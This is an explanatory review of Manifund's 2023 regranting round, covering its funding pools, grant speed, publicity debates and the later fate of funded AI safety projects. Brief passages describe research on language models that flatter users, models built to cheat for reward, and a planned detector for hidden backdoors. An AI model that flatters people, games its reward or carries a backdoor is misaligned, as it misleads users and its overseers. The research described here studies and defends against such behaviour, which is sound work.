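# Manifund's 2023 regranting round: what its organisers and critics learned from it

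## What was the 2023 round, and who has reviewed it?

Manifund is a small American charity that runs a website for funding other people's projects. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Manifund called itself Manifold's charitable arm in an early version of its announcement of the 2023 round, and its legal name is still Manifold for Charity. Most of the money it moved in 2023 went to AI safety, research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many of its users come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good.

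Manifund ran its first regranting round in the second half of 2023. In regranting, a donor gives a grant budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund. At a conventional foundation, staff or a committee weigh applications and have to agree. About sixteen regrantors took part in the 2023 round and gave away roughly $1.9 million, most of it from a single anonymous donor. By late 2026 Manifund put the total granted through regrantors at $5.64 million, so the 2023 round accounts for about a third of it.

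### One grant, start to finish

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and a few colleagues wanted to spend six months finding out whether a new line of research, which they called developmental interpretability, was worth pursuing. They suspected that a neural network learns some of its abilities during training in abrupt shifts, like water freezing, and that these shifts leave recognisable structure inside the network. Researchers who tracked the shifts might then understand what the network had learned. The group, which later founded the research organisation Timaeus, did not yet have funding for this research.

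The team's money came from the anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls D. D gave to Manifold for Charity and named the people who would spend the gift. One was Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who had a budget of up to about $400,000. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, so he already had a view of what the team could do. He gave the project $100,000 and posted his reasons on its public page, calling the team "quite capable of tackling this problem".

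Three more regrantors, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, then added money from their own budgets. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, puts the total at $143,200. Those three budgets came from a separate pool that Manifund had funded itself, so D paid for about 70% of the grant.

Manifund's staff have to approve a grant before the recipient gets any money. In its launch post, Manifund said this step checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. The regrantor judges whether the research is any good. Once staff approve the grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site for them to withdraw. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient.

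The grants are public, including who gave and received the money, how much, for what and why. Manifund advised anyone whose project was too sensitive to make public to try other funders. Applicants who knew no regrantor could use the open call, a public listing where anyone can post a project for regrantors or the public to fund.

### Why Manifund tried it

Manifund copied the regranting model from the Future Fund, a foundation funded with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Manifund says that the Future Fund distributed about $100 million over the six months of its programme, and that its staff came to see regranting as the most promising method they had tried. The foundation closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

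The people behind Manifund had dealt with the Future Fund as recipients. An offer from one of its regrantors had started Manifold Markets' first round of investment. Manifund had also received $500,000 from the Future Fund in 2022 for a program that let Manifold's users choose which charities received donations. Austin Chen, Manifund's cofounder, wrote in forum comments in 2026 that the charity was still in litigation with FTX's bankruptcy estate over that grant.

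The collapse also slowed down everybody else's grants. Chen and Weinberg, who ran Manifund together, wrote in Manifund's review of 2023 that waiting times had become especially long and that they had experienced this themselves. A single person with a budget can approve a grant sooner than a committee. They expected regrantors to have better information too, since a researcher knows which colleagues are good and can suggest a project to them. They saw regranting as a middle option for donors, between picking every project themselves and leaving the whole decision to a foundation.

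Their other reasons were more practical. They had already built the website, legal entity and payout process for a small grants contest with the blogger Scott Alexander, and they were "in a lull anyways" while they waited for its results. They also hoped that regrantors would later take part in impact certificates, the scheme they found most exciting, in which investors buy shares in a charitable project and get paid if it later wins a prize.

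Money was harder to find. Manifund unsuccessfully pitched Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), and Lightspeed, another funder. The 2023 round happened mainly because Manifund was introduced to D in May of that year. D liked the Future Fund's arrangement, wanted to choose which regrantors to back, and offered $1.5 million for the year.

Manifund changed a few things about the model. Anyone, not only D, could add to a regrantor's budget, and Manifund posted every grant online. Its regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund's had been paid, because Chen could not settle on a good way to pay them (by the hour, by the grant or by commission) and suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives.

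### Two pools

D chose the five large regrantors. The names that appear in different parts of Manifund's review are Hubinger and his Anthropic colleague Tristan Hume, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the AI researchers Adam Gleave and Leopold Aschenbrenner. They shared a pool of $1.4 million, and each could spend up to about $400,000 of it, so they could not all have spent the maximum.

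Chen and Weinberg thought five regrantors were too few. They wanted more discussion among regrantors and a wider spread of grants, so they added eleven small regrantors with about $50,000 each, from a second pool of $400,000. Manifund paid for this pool from its own budget, mostly with a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety work. These budgets also add up to more than their pool, by about $150,000. Chen and Weinberg say they planned this because they expected some regrantors to drop out or do little.

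The organisers chose the second group themselves, which let them gamble on people with little or no record as grantmakers. They called this "hits-based delegating", after the idea that a funder can accept many failures if a few grants succeed hugely. They also gave themselves $50,000 each, which drew objections as soon as the round opened. Chen argued that they could not build a good tool for regrantors without using it.

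Published counts of the regrantors differ, mainly because people joined and left. Manifund (2023) put the number at about 12 on its page for the round. The July 2023 launch post gives 14, and the two groups in the later review add up to 16. After the launch, Manifund opened applications and approved Kidd, Renan Araujo, Joel Becker and Nuño Sempere, while some others withdrew or never became active. With four additions, two departures would account for the rise from 14 to 16, but Chen and Weinberg do not say how many people left.

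### What the year's totals cover

Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects in 2023. That total covers all the charity's programs for outside projects, so it slightly overstates the size of the regranting round. Impact certificates accounted for 34 of the projects but only $45,000 of the money. The other 54 received grants totalling $2.012 million.

About $95,000 of the grant money came from unaffiliated donors, most of whom had found a project through the open call. The remaining $1.92 million or so came from regrantors.

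This is slightly more than the $1.8 million in the two pools ($1.4 million and $400,000), and Chen and Weinberg do not explain the difference. Perhaps the $1.4 million was a planning figure and D's full original offer of $1.5 million was eventually distributed, though this is a guess. That would bring the total to $1.9 million, which is much closer. The gap changes nothing important about the round, but the total can't safely be stated more exactly than "roughly $1.9 million".

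Technical AI safety, meaning research on AI systems themselves as opposed to policy, took $1.57 million across 27 projects. The next largest areas were science and technology ($118,000), AI governance ($112,000) and biosecurity ($97,000). These sums overlap because Manifund could file one project under several headings. They also cover all programmes, not only regranting, but this makes little difference for technical AI safety. Even if all the money from certificates and outside donors had gone to that area, regrantors would still have supplied about $1.43 million of the $1.57 million, which is three quarters of all they gave.

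Manifund counts money as "sent" when it reaches the recipient's account on the site. At the time of the review, users had withdrawn $1.62 million in total.

### Who has reviewed it

Everyone who has reviewed the round at any length ran it, spent its money or went to work for Manifund afterwards. They are often frank about what went wrong, but they also had reasons to want the programme to continue.

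Chen and Weinberg's review of 2023 is the fullest account and the source of nearly all the numbers above. Manifund's working copy contains a screenshot of the year's figures from 17 January 2024, so the finished review dates from about then or a little later. Chen and Weinberg were grading their own work when they gave the large regrantors' programme 7/10 and the small regrantors' 8/10. Weinberg worked on Manifund full time and Chen about half time. They were married to each other, and both held budgets. Weinberg had put some of hers into the Timaeus grant, which they present as a highlight. Two of the other small regrantors, Becker and Abramovitch, commented on the draft. The review also includes a request for donations near the top, partly to cover salaries, though Chen says he has never taken a salary from Manifund. D's opinion of the grants appears only second hand, in Chen and Weinberg's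 report that D found them somewhat better than expected at a midpoint check in September.

Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* is the only extended account by a regrantor who did not work for Manifund. He was a regrantor in the second half of 2023. His opening says 2022, but Manifund had no regranting programme that year, and he later blames a shortage of leads on how isolated he had been in 2023. His eight grants total $51,000, almost exactly a small regrantor's budget. The post came before Chen and Weinberg's review, which links to it, and probably dates from about December 2023, since Becker mentions five months of regranting in a comment beneath it.

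Becker was an unpaid volunteer, but he had ties to the programme. Chen had once taken part in a fellowship that Becker ran, and Becker helped Manifund's founders with strategy during the round. He held a budget again in 2025, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists him among the former regrantors the staff hope to fund again. Even so, he is more willing than Manifund to say that his own advantages as a grantmaker turned out smaller than he had thought.

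Jesse Richardson's review appeared in the spring of 2025, just after Manifund announced its 2025 regrantors. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and took no part in the 2023 decisions, which gives him some distance. He picks three grants he admires and three he thinks were a poor fit for regranting, and calls his judgments "low-confidence, hot takes". Chen adds comments throughout. The post also includes an appeal for donors to fund the 2025 programme. Only two of the six grants, Timaeus and the newsletter ChinaTalk, clearly go back to 2023, so the post reviews Manifund's regranting in general more than the first round.

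The 2026 posts are mainly meant to raise funds or recruit regrantors, though they also review past grants. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Chen and a colleague treat the Timaeus grant as a startup investment and estimate its return. They mention a merger in June "of this year", so the post dates from mid-2026 or later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) repeats that estimate and adds five more successes, most of them from 2023. The staff say openly that they are showing hits, because they think a few large successes can justify a whole programme. That may be so, but the list doesn't show how often the grants failed. A third post, Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, invites people with at least $50,000 to donate to become regrantors with their own money.

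Manifund has a financial stake in these appeals. The charity is funded mainly by a 5% fee, and it asks donors to the 2026 round for the same share. It wants to raise at least $2 million and is aiming for $5 million, so the fee would bring in $100,000 to $250,000 for its own operations. Chen estimated in 2026 that Manifund had about $400,000 in unrestricted assets, enough for three to six months.

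## Did the money move quickly and openly, and did regrantors use their budgets well?

Manifund's main promise to grantees was speed. At launch, it promised that deciding to fund a project, then checking the grant and sending the money, would take less than two weeks in total. But it counted from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient, so someone who posted a project on the open call and waited two months for a regrantor to get in touch could still have had a fast grant by this measure.

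### How long did decisions take?

Some regrantors moved very quickly. Ethan Perez, who was mentoring junior AI safety researchers, told Leopold Aschenbrenner that their projects were badly short of computing power. Aschenbrenner gave them $200,000 within a few days, and another $200,000 two months later after seeing their progress. Gavriel Kleinwaks, the only regrantor focused on biosecurity, gave $41,700 to a team with an October deadline for a proposal to the British government. Manifund picked both grants as highlights, so they don't show how fast regrantors usually moved.

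The first weeks were slow. In *Manifund: what we're funding (week 1)*, Austin Chen (2023) reported on 15 July that about $70,000 had been committed across six large grants, and was unhappy with the amount. Chen guessed that regrantors were busy, that write-ups took a while, and that there was some "funder chicken", where several funders like a project and each waits for another to pay for it. Manifund held an online "grantathon" to get write-ups finished.

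Funding had picked up by August, with more than $600,000 newly committed across 12 projects, but applicants were still waiting for responses. In that month's newsletter, Manifund said it was "less happy" with its feedback and response times, and asked applicants to follow up with staff if they had heard nothing for a week.

Funder chicken hadn't gone away either, though regrantors found ways around it. Weinberg offered to add 10% to whatever another regrantor gave the Timaeus team, and Hubinger accepted. Becker sometimes made a small early grant to show others he was interested. Several regrantors independently liked Apollo Research, a new organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch agreed to jointly give it $310,000, the largest grant up to then. Regrantors' independence doesn't help much when a project costs more than one of them wants to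 pay. A conventional fund has less of this problem internally, since its managers vote on one shared budget.

The open call added to the delays. It brought in 150 projects in 2023, and Chen and Weinberg gave it 6/10, their lowest grade for any part of the regranting work. They complained of the constant work of screening applications, many of which seemed weak or unsuitable. Regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves, although Chen put half of his own budget into open-call projects.

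In their review, Chen and Weinberg say that Manifund got money to grantees faster than some other funders did, and that it had done "a lot better" on turnaround times. They give no figures for this.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of a similar size to similar people. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*, give its median response time as 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. Manifund's forecast of two weeks is about half that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Manifund made its forecast at launch and left out the wait for a first conversation, while the LTFF measured how long people actually waited for a response.

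A quick response from the LTFF didn't always lead to quick money, however. By the summer of 2023 it was so short of funds that it had put on hold about 40% of the grants above its quality bar. For those applicants, a regrantor with money to spend could have been much faster, whatever the medians were.

Open Philanthropy's stated timeline was slower. It says that a typical investigation takes one to three months, though a small or urgent grant can take a week or less. In November 2024, Mathieu Putz, a grantmaker there, commented on Austin Chen's (2024) *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors*, which advertised a review of AI safety research that needed under $20,000. Putz wrote that his team would probably have decided on the review in much less than three months, though he wished its response times were faster in general. Chen replied that SFF had taken about five months that year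 to decide on Manifund's own application. The exchange is about 2024, so it doesn't show who was faster in 2023, but it suggests that three months is the wrong benchmark for a $10,000 grant.

### How long did payment take?

Manifund's claim is easier to believe here, although it published no figures for this step either. One grantee who commented on Becker's reflections praised Manifund for paying promptly and said that other funders had sent money nine months after promising it. Manifund's own staff did the legal checks, whereas at Open Philanthropy an outside partner also had to approve each grant. Open Philanthropy's median time from the start of formal approval to payment in 2023 was 23 days for individuals, 25 for American nonprofits, 47 for international grantees and 52 for universities.

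Foreign grantees had a harder time at Manifund too. The payment company Wise closed Manifund's account during the summer, which made international transfers slower to arrange and more expensive. Chen put the currency costs at about 0.5% with Wise and 3–4% with PayPal, or about $250 versus $1,500–2,000 on a $50,000 grant.

Manifund probably moved money quickly when a regrantor already knew the applicant and could cover the whole cost. There is no good evidence that it did so for applicants the regrantor didn't know.

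### Should applications be public?

In its 2023 funding application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund said posting everything online would build trust, show applicants what funders were looking for, and let new grantmakers earn a track record. It also hoped outsiders would see good projects and add money.

Manifund's public proposals attracted outside money and attention on a modest scale. About forty people with no earlier connection to Manifund gave a total of $95,000. Somebody contacted Ryan Kidd about funding MATS after seeing its Manifund page. A proposal from Lantern Bioworks, a startup that wanted to prevent tooth decay with a modified bacterium, reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. Brian Wang, who had applied for money to develop antiviral drugs, called the open discussion with Becker "a breath of fresh air".

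Hoogland makes the strongest claim, saying in Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that other funders could see who had backed Timaeus and why, and that he is "pretty sure" this helped it win later money from SFF and others. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have raised that money anyway. These accounts all come from people who liked the system enough to use it, most of whom got money through it.

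Chen and Weinberg had expected that seeing good grants would persuade people to donate to the regrantors' budgets, but very little money arrived that way because donors preferred to pick projects themselves. Becker noticed only one person, Cullen O'Keefe, giving to regrantors, and most of O'Keefe's money went to Becker.

#### Private details

On the day of the launch, Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on the LTFF, suggested that some information, such as a request involving medical expenses, should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen replied that he held the unusual view that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, apart from things like instructions for building bombs. He said that openness had worked well for Manifold, and that people had alternatives because Manifund was one small funder among several. He put the chance of changing the policy within a year at perhaps 30%.

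Another commenter pointed out that Manifund could keep its discussions public but make them harder to find by searching for an applicant's name. Otherwise, applicants with rare names are more exposed than a John Smith, because an employer who looks them up might find their request for help with medical bills. This is a good objection, and it holds despite Chen's argument about other funders. Manifund could have hidden the pages from search engines while losing little of the public reasoning it cared about.

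#### Promotion

The newsletters caused a different argument. In the first, Chen asked readers to help fund Holly Elmore, who wanted to organise a movement for a moratorium on the most advanced AI. He praised her "stellar track record" at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and at Harvard's effective altruism group.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who described himself as a fan of Elmore, called this "hagiography". He thought Elmore's published work at Rethink Priorities was typical, and doubted that Chen knew much about the work at Harvard. Chen asked what they disagreed about in practice, since he expected donors to be happy a year later that they had funded Elmore. Stein-Perlman answered that he objected to how Chen had presented the evidence, and that one-sided write-ups bothered him most when they came with a request for money. He expected the campaign mostly to fail, because most advocacy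 does, but agreed that Chen would probably still think the grant had been reasonable.

Others thought he was being too harsh, since readers could tell that the newsletter was hype. Elmore wasn't offended, largely agreed with him about the work at Rethink Priorities, and said it was important to question this kind of praise when money was involved. She also thought Chen had done nothing wrong. Chen called the criticism a "weird nitpick" and said he wouldn't change the summary.

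I think Stein-Perlman had the stronger argument, because another reader commented that they were less likely to fund projects based on descriptions that might be hype, since checking them took time. Manifund wanted small donors to rely on its public write-ups, so it needed those donors to believe them.

#### Projects that can't be public

Manifund sent sensitive projects to the LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy. The LTFF's records give a rough idea of how many people this affects. According to Bergal and colleagues, 52 of the fund's 327 grantees (16%) between January 2022 and April 2023 asked it not to publish a report on their grant. They received $1.41 million, about 11% of the money. Some might have accepted a public page if it had been the only way to get funded. But Manifund published applications before anyone had agreed to fund them, so an applicant could give up their privacy and still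 not get a grant.

### How did large and small regrantors compare?

Chen and Weinberg's grades of 7/10 for the large regrantors and 8/10 for the small ones are mostly about how actively people took part. The published figures look like this:

| | Large regrantors | Small regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 11 |
| Planned pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
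| Average per grant supported | about $93,000 | about $10,000 |

The averages are approximate because they divide the planned pools by the number of grants. The grants also varied widely in size. Aschenbrenner's $400,000 to the Perez projects is more than a quarter of the large pool, and without it the average falls to about $71,000. Gleave gave $10,500 for introductory teaching material on the mathematics behind Timaeus's research.

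Hubinger made nine grants. If the 15 grants are a full count, the other four large regrantors made only six without him. Manifund wished they had been more active and had talked more with the other regrantors. It thinks they weren't because D had picked well-known people with good judgment, who were already busy, and because $400,000 was too little to justify spending much of their time looking for projects.

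The small regrantors spread their money more widely, but the figures don't show that they were better at finding new projects, since both groups initiated an average of exactly one grant per person. The small regrantors also made about ten times as many grant decisions per dollar, which matters for a charity with two staff. Their higher grade makes sense if the aim was to try out new grantmakers and get them talking to each other, but it isn't evidence that their grants did more good.

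Chen and Weinberg admit that they found the grants' quality hard to judge, because they had handed the decisions to people who knew more than they did. They say almost every grant met at least one of three tests: somebody with special knowledge had assessed it, it made something happen that otherwise wouldn't have (or made it happen sooner when that mattered), or it was an obviously good grant of the kind the LTFF would make. This is a low bar because Manifund chose regrantors for their special knowledge, so nearly any grant could pass the first test.

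D's favourable verdict in September is more independent, and D was open to renewing the programme. But D gave that verdict at the midpoint, before the large regrantors had spent much of their money.

### What Becker learned

Becker had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage. He had run a selective fellowship and thought he could find good people the same way. But only one of his eight grants, $10,000 to Greg Sadler's organisation GAP, came from asking his network for recommendations. Another, $7,200 to Robert Long for research on AI consciousness, came from something he already knew privately. Together, these two grants made up about a third of his spending.

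He had a few guesses about why. Leads seemed to come from talking to people in person, and he had spent an isolated year. His budget was too small for the most exciting kind of suggestion, which was for a particular person to start a particular organisation. And the people he asked didn't usually think up new projects. The person who recommended Sadler had already funded him through an earlier regranting programme.

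This made Becker worry about giving regrantors more money. A regrantor's first few grants go to the best opportunities they know about, so those grants look unusually good, and the next few may be much worse. Manifund, however, raised the budgets of Hubinger and Abramovitch by $50,000 each in August as a reward for good grants, and told Open Philanthropy that it wanted to do more of this.

Becker was still happy with his decisions. He was the first donor to nearly all his projects, and most later received significant money from others. He thought this showed that his peers valued his judgment, though it could also mean that later funders were following his lead.

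He was most struck by how responsible he felt. Wasting $100,000 a year is worse than wasting $10,000, but he thought the social pressure mattered more. A project might not happen without him, and he didn't want to look stupid publicly in front of colleagues. Feeling this responsible made his earlier charitable giving seem careless, and he planned to stop his recurring donations and give larger sums less often. This is probably the best argument for public grants in any of the reviews, because it concerns how well the grantmaker thinks as well as who reads the result.

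### The year-end rush

Gooen had also warned on launch day that regrantors "might not actually spend much of their money", because it is hard to get good groups to apply. Chen replied that this was one of his top concerns. He said regrantors had received their budgets a few weeks earlier and were spending more slowly than he had expected, but he hoped the launch would bring in applications.

For a while the money seemed to move quickly and openly. After about a month, Manifund had committed $670,000, roughly a third of the round's money, and estimated that it could productively give out another $1 million immediately. But regrantors used their budgets unevenly. Hubinger wrote on a Manifund grant page that he was "starting to run out of money", and Manifund had a waiting list of qualified people who wanted budgets, while other large regrantors had plenty left. Manifund couldn't simply move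 that money to keener people, because D had chosen who would spend it.

With a couple of weeks left in the year, a large part of D's pool still looked likely to go unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave made last-minute recommendations to use up their remaining budgets, which brought the regrantors' total offers above what Manifund had left to give. Manifund refused two grants that it would have approved at any other time, and later apologised for what was probably "a pretty bad experience" for the two applicants.

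The likely cause is that the large regrantors' maximum budgets added up to about $600,000 more than their pool. This works as long as regrantors leave enough of their budgets unspent, but here more of them than expected tried to spend at the same time. This is an inference from the published figures, as Chen and Weinberg say only that they hadn't anticipated the influx. But they had planned for inactivity among the small regrantors, so they probably didn't count on all five large regrantors spending everything.

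The deadline made the problem worse, because a regrantor who expects to keep a budget until December has little reason to hurry, then a strong reason to spend it on something on the last day. Chen and Weinberg doubted that the best projects had all happened to appear in the final weeks. They thought regrantors could have either found slightly better projects earlier or funded the same ones sooner. They wanted to set up future budgets so that nobody had a reason to wait until a week before the deadline.

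### After the grant

Chen and Weinberg thought Manifund gave grantees only slightly better feedback than other funders did. Regrantors explained their decisions in public, but as far as the two could tell, most had little contact with grantees after the money went out. Manifund offered no further support. Gooen had suggested hiring someone full time to gather information on applicants and follow up on their progress. Chen was open to the idea, but Manifund still had the same two staff at the end of the year.

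Although its process is slower, Open Philanthropy commonly checks in with grantees every six months. At Manifund, the frequency of check-ins depended on the people involved. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, sent monthly updates to Abramovitch, who had funded him with $25,000. Chen and Weinberg considered asking all regrantors to check in monthly.

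## What became of the projects it funded?

Manifund's boldest claim is that the Timaeus grant alone has justified all the money its regrantors had ever given away. When the Timaeus team applied in the summer of 2023, it told Manifund that it had no other funding yet but had applied to SFF and Lightspeed. Four regrantors gave $143,000. SFF added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to combine theory and experiments to give people better grounds for confidence that an AI system is safe. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

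### Did one grant pay for the whole programme?

Manifund (2026) treats Timaeus as a startup and its donors as investors. If a startup sells a tenth of itself for $600,000 and another tenth for $32 million three years later, its value has grown about 53-fold, from $6 million to $320 million. The multiple is the same for any other fraction, as long as both sales are of the same fraction.

The $32 million is the 20% of Resolution's grant that Manifund credits to Timaeus. Manifund divides it by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get 53, then multiplies the regrantors' $143,000 by 53. This puts the regrantors' stake at $7.6 million, compared with $5.2 million for all of Manifund's regranting up to then.

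The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Manifund counts each year's donations as one round, so there were three more rounds after 2023. If Timaeus had sold a fraction x of itself in each of them, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million × (1 − x)³.

The $160 million isn't all certain either. In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders explain that $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power they need. Both corrections matter:

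| Share sold in each later round | Stake, counting $160 million | Stake, counting $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dilution | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 10% | $5.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 20% | $3.9 million | $2.6 million |

With the full grant, the stake is worth more than $5.2 million only if Timaeus sold less than about 12% of its equity in each funding round. Startups often sell around 20% in an early round. With only the base amount, the stake is worth slightly less than $5.2 million even before dilution.

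On the other hand, 20% may be too little credit for Timaeus. Four of the seven people Resolution names as its founding team came from Timaeus, and the other three came from the British government's AI Security Institute. If Timaeus deserves half the credit, the stake is worth almost $10 million even after three rounds of 20% dilution. But Resolution's research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and doesn't mention Timaeus. With the same dilution, Timaeus would need about 27% of the credit for the regrantors to break even, and nobody can say whether it deserves that much.

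Much more money was also available by 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety and related work in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Almost any good team still around to apply would have received some of the 53-fold increase.

The more basic problem is that Manifund's calculation measures money raised rather than impact. The $160 million is what Resolution's research will cost, and the calculation will still give 53 if the research fails. An investor also earns the full return on a share even if somebody else would have bought it, whereas a donor achieves only the difference the donation made. Hoogland credits the grant with letting the team start "months earlier", which is valuable but much less than creating Timaeus.

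Manifund argues that a few months can matter enormously, citing *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. But three months gained in 2023 help at that point only if the team is still three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and a later shortage of staff or money could easily have erased that gain.

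Commenters on Manifund's Effective Altruism Forum post of the argument mostly discussed how to reward early donors, not the sum. One suggested that if a small funder gives $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant should go back to the small funder. People would then have a reason to fund a project quickly when they expect a bigger funder to like it, which is the opposite of funder chicken.

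The research itself may be a better test. The project proposed in 2023 was supposed to determine whether developmental interpretability was viable. After its first months of work, Timaeus concluded that it was, because enough important structure seemed to form in distinct stages, though it no longer predicted that all structure would. Richardson agrees, but says he isn't well placed to judge the research agenda. Hubinger, who gave most of the money, is better placed, but he was advising Timaeus by the time it launched in October 2023.

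A follow-on project had less impressive results. In 2024 the team asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply its methods to four practical safety problems, and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that work on one problem led to a position paper and a conference paper. Work on another contributed to a project that the team never published, though some of the ideas ended up in a later paper. The team didn't build the planned detector for hidden backdoors in models, and it never started the fourth project as proposed. It gives its funding shortfall and changing priorities as the reasons.

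### The other successes

Besides Timaeus, Manifund (2026) lists five successes in its appeal for new donors. The grants seem to have mattered much more to some of these projects than to others.

Apollo Research received the most money, $335,000 from Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch, though it probably needed the funding less than any other project. Open Philanthropy had given it about $1.5 million in June 2023, and SFF about $500,000. Apollo told Manifund's users that it could already pay its staff for about a year but wanted to hire for three more positions. It said several funders had assumed somebody else would cover the gap. Apollo has since grown from eight people to about forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund calls this grant "less exciting" than some others because of the earlier money. It estimates a tenfold return, based on its own guess that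 Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026.

The smallest grant on the list, $2,500 from Austin Chen to Neuronpedia in July 2023, had a better outcome. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players helped explain what parts of a neural network do. Its founder, Johnny Lin, later turned it into open-source research software that DeepMind and Anthropic use. In a final report on Manifund, Lin thanks the staff for "being our first donors". An early Neuronpedia post mentions a three-month "EA grant" that was about to run out, without naming the funder, so Manifund may not have been the only early funder, but $2,500 was still a small amount to spend for helping at that stage.

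Joseph Bloom's grant worked out in a way nobody had planned. A private donor, Dylan Mavrides, matched Abramovitch's $25,000. Bloom had already done six months of independent research, and the money paid for about six more. In a progress report to Manifund, he wrote that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and that other people's advances might have made some of it redundant. After talking to other researchers and both donors, he switched to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler pieces that people can interpret. He then released a widely used software library for them, and now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute. A funder who judged the grant strictly against the original proposal would have called it a disappointment, so its outcome is a point in favour of Becker's rule of investing in "people not projects".

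Becker's best-known grant is the $7,200 he gave Robert Long in October 2023. Long asked for five weeks' salary in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*. Becker calculated that interviews, articles and job applications were taking up about 20 hours of Long's week, and paid him $60 an hour to spend that time on research instead. He disclosed that they had been housemates, and admitted that Long didn't "need" the money in some sense. Long finished a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' reports about themselves could be evidence of moral status. Long later called the grant "absolutely clutch" on Manifund, but he was already writing the paper when Becker funded him, so the grant probably sped it up. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it would be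 hard to credit all of that to five weeks' pay.

ChinaTalk got about $38,000 from Becker and Hubinger between September 2023 and August 2024. The newsletter had been running on $35,000 a year, and Manifund says this was the first outside money it had received. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting. By spring 2025 the newsletter's audience had grown from 26,000 to 51,000, and Richardson praised its early coverage of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It now has five full-time staff and several institutional funders, though the funders arrived slowly. Becker writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that most of the projects he funded had by then attracted significant money from others, with ChinaTalk the main exception. This strengthens the case that there was a real funding gap, since other funders apparently weren't about to fill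 it.

The last hit came from a grant made just after 2023 ended. In January 2024, Hendrycks gave $190,000 to pay consultants for a set of questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions became the WMDP benchmark, which researchers use to test whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 4,157 questions and a removal method developed with them. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so he was funding work that his own organisation would publish. The date suggests the grant could have been one of the recommendations from the year-end rush, but Manifund doesn't say so.

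Becker also gives some indirect evidence about whether projects would have been funded without him. He passed over several he liked because he thought other people could evaluate them with less effort, and grantmakers with more expertise than him funded every one. His money would have done little for those projects except fund them sooner. By contrast, he says that three of his grantees, including Long, wouldn't have asked anyone for funding without him.

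### What came of the $400,000?

Manifund's list of hits does not include the round's largest grant, $400,000 from Aschenbrenner for the Perez projects. The grant used up his whole budget, and a critic later asked for a retrospective on what it had achieved.

At the start, 11 full-time researchers, eight of them from MATS, worked on four projects. One looked for failures caused by training models on human feedback, such as flattering users or repeating their mistakes. Another tested whether debates between AI systems could help a weaker judge reach the right answer. A third tried to make a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately how it reached its answer. The fourth tried to create models that deliberately cheat for reward so that researchers could study them.

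On 24 October 2023, Perez reported to Manifund that two projects had led to submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, one on flattery and the other on extending training on human feedback to models that handle images as well as text. Three more projects were under way. He expected a paper on written reasoning in about two months, and public results on debate and reward cheating within about four. He had roughly six weeks of funding left. Aschenbrenner gave the second $200,000 on the basis of this report.

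The grant's public page has no later report. At least two papers that Perez co-wrote fit his descriptions: *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, from October 2023, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, from February 2024. Both became well known in the field. The grant looks productive, but matching papers to it by subject and date doesn't show how much of the $400,000 went into each. A one-page final report could have shown that, and whether Perez started new projects with the money, as he had said he might.

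### Grants that fitted badly

Richardson's 2025 review is the only one that names disappointing grants as well as good ones. His favourites are Timaeus, ChinaTalk and a review of AI safety research that Gavin Leech updated in 2024. Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors, then $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and $12,000 from other donors. His 2024 edition came out that December, but got about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the 2023 edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant.

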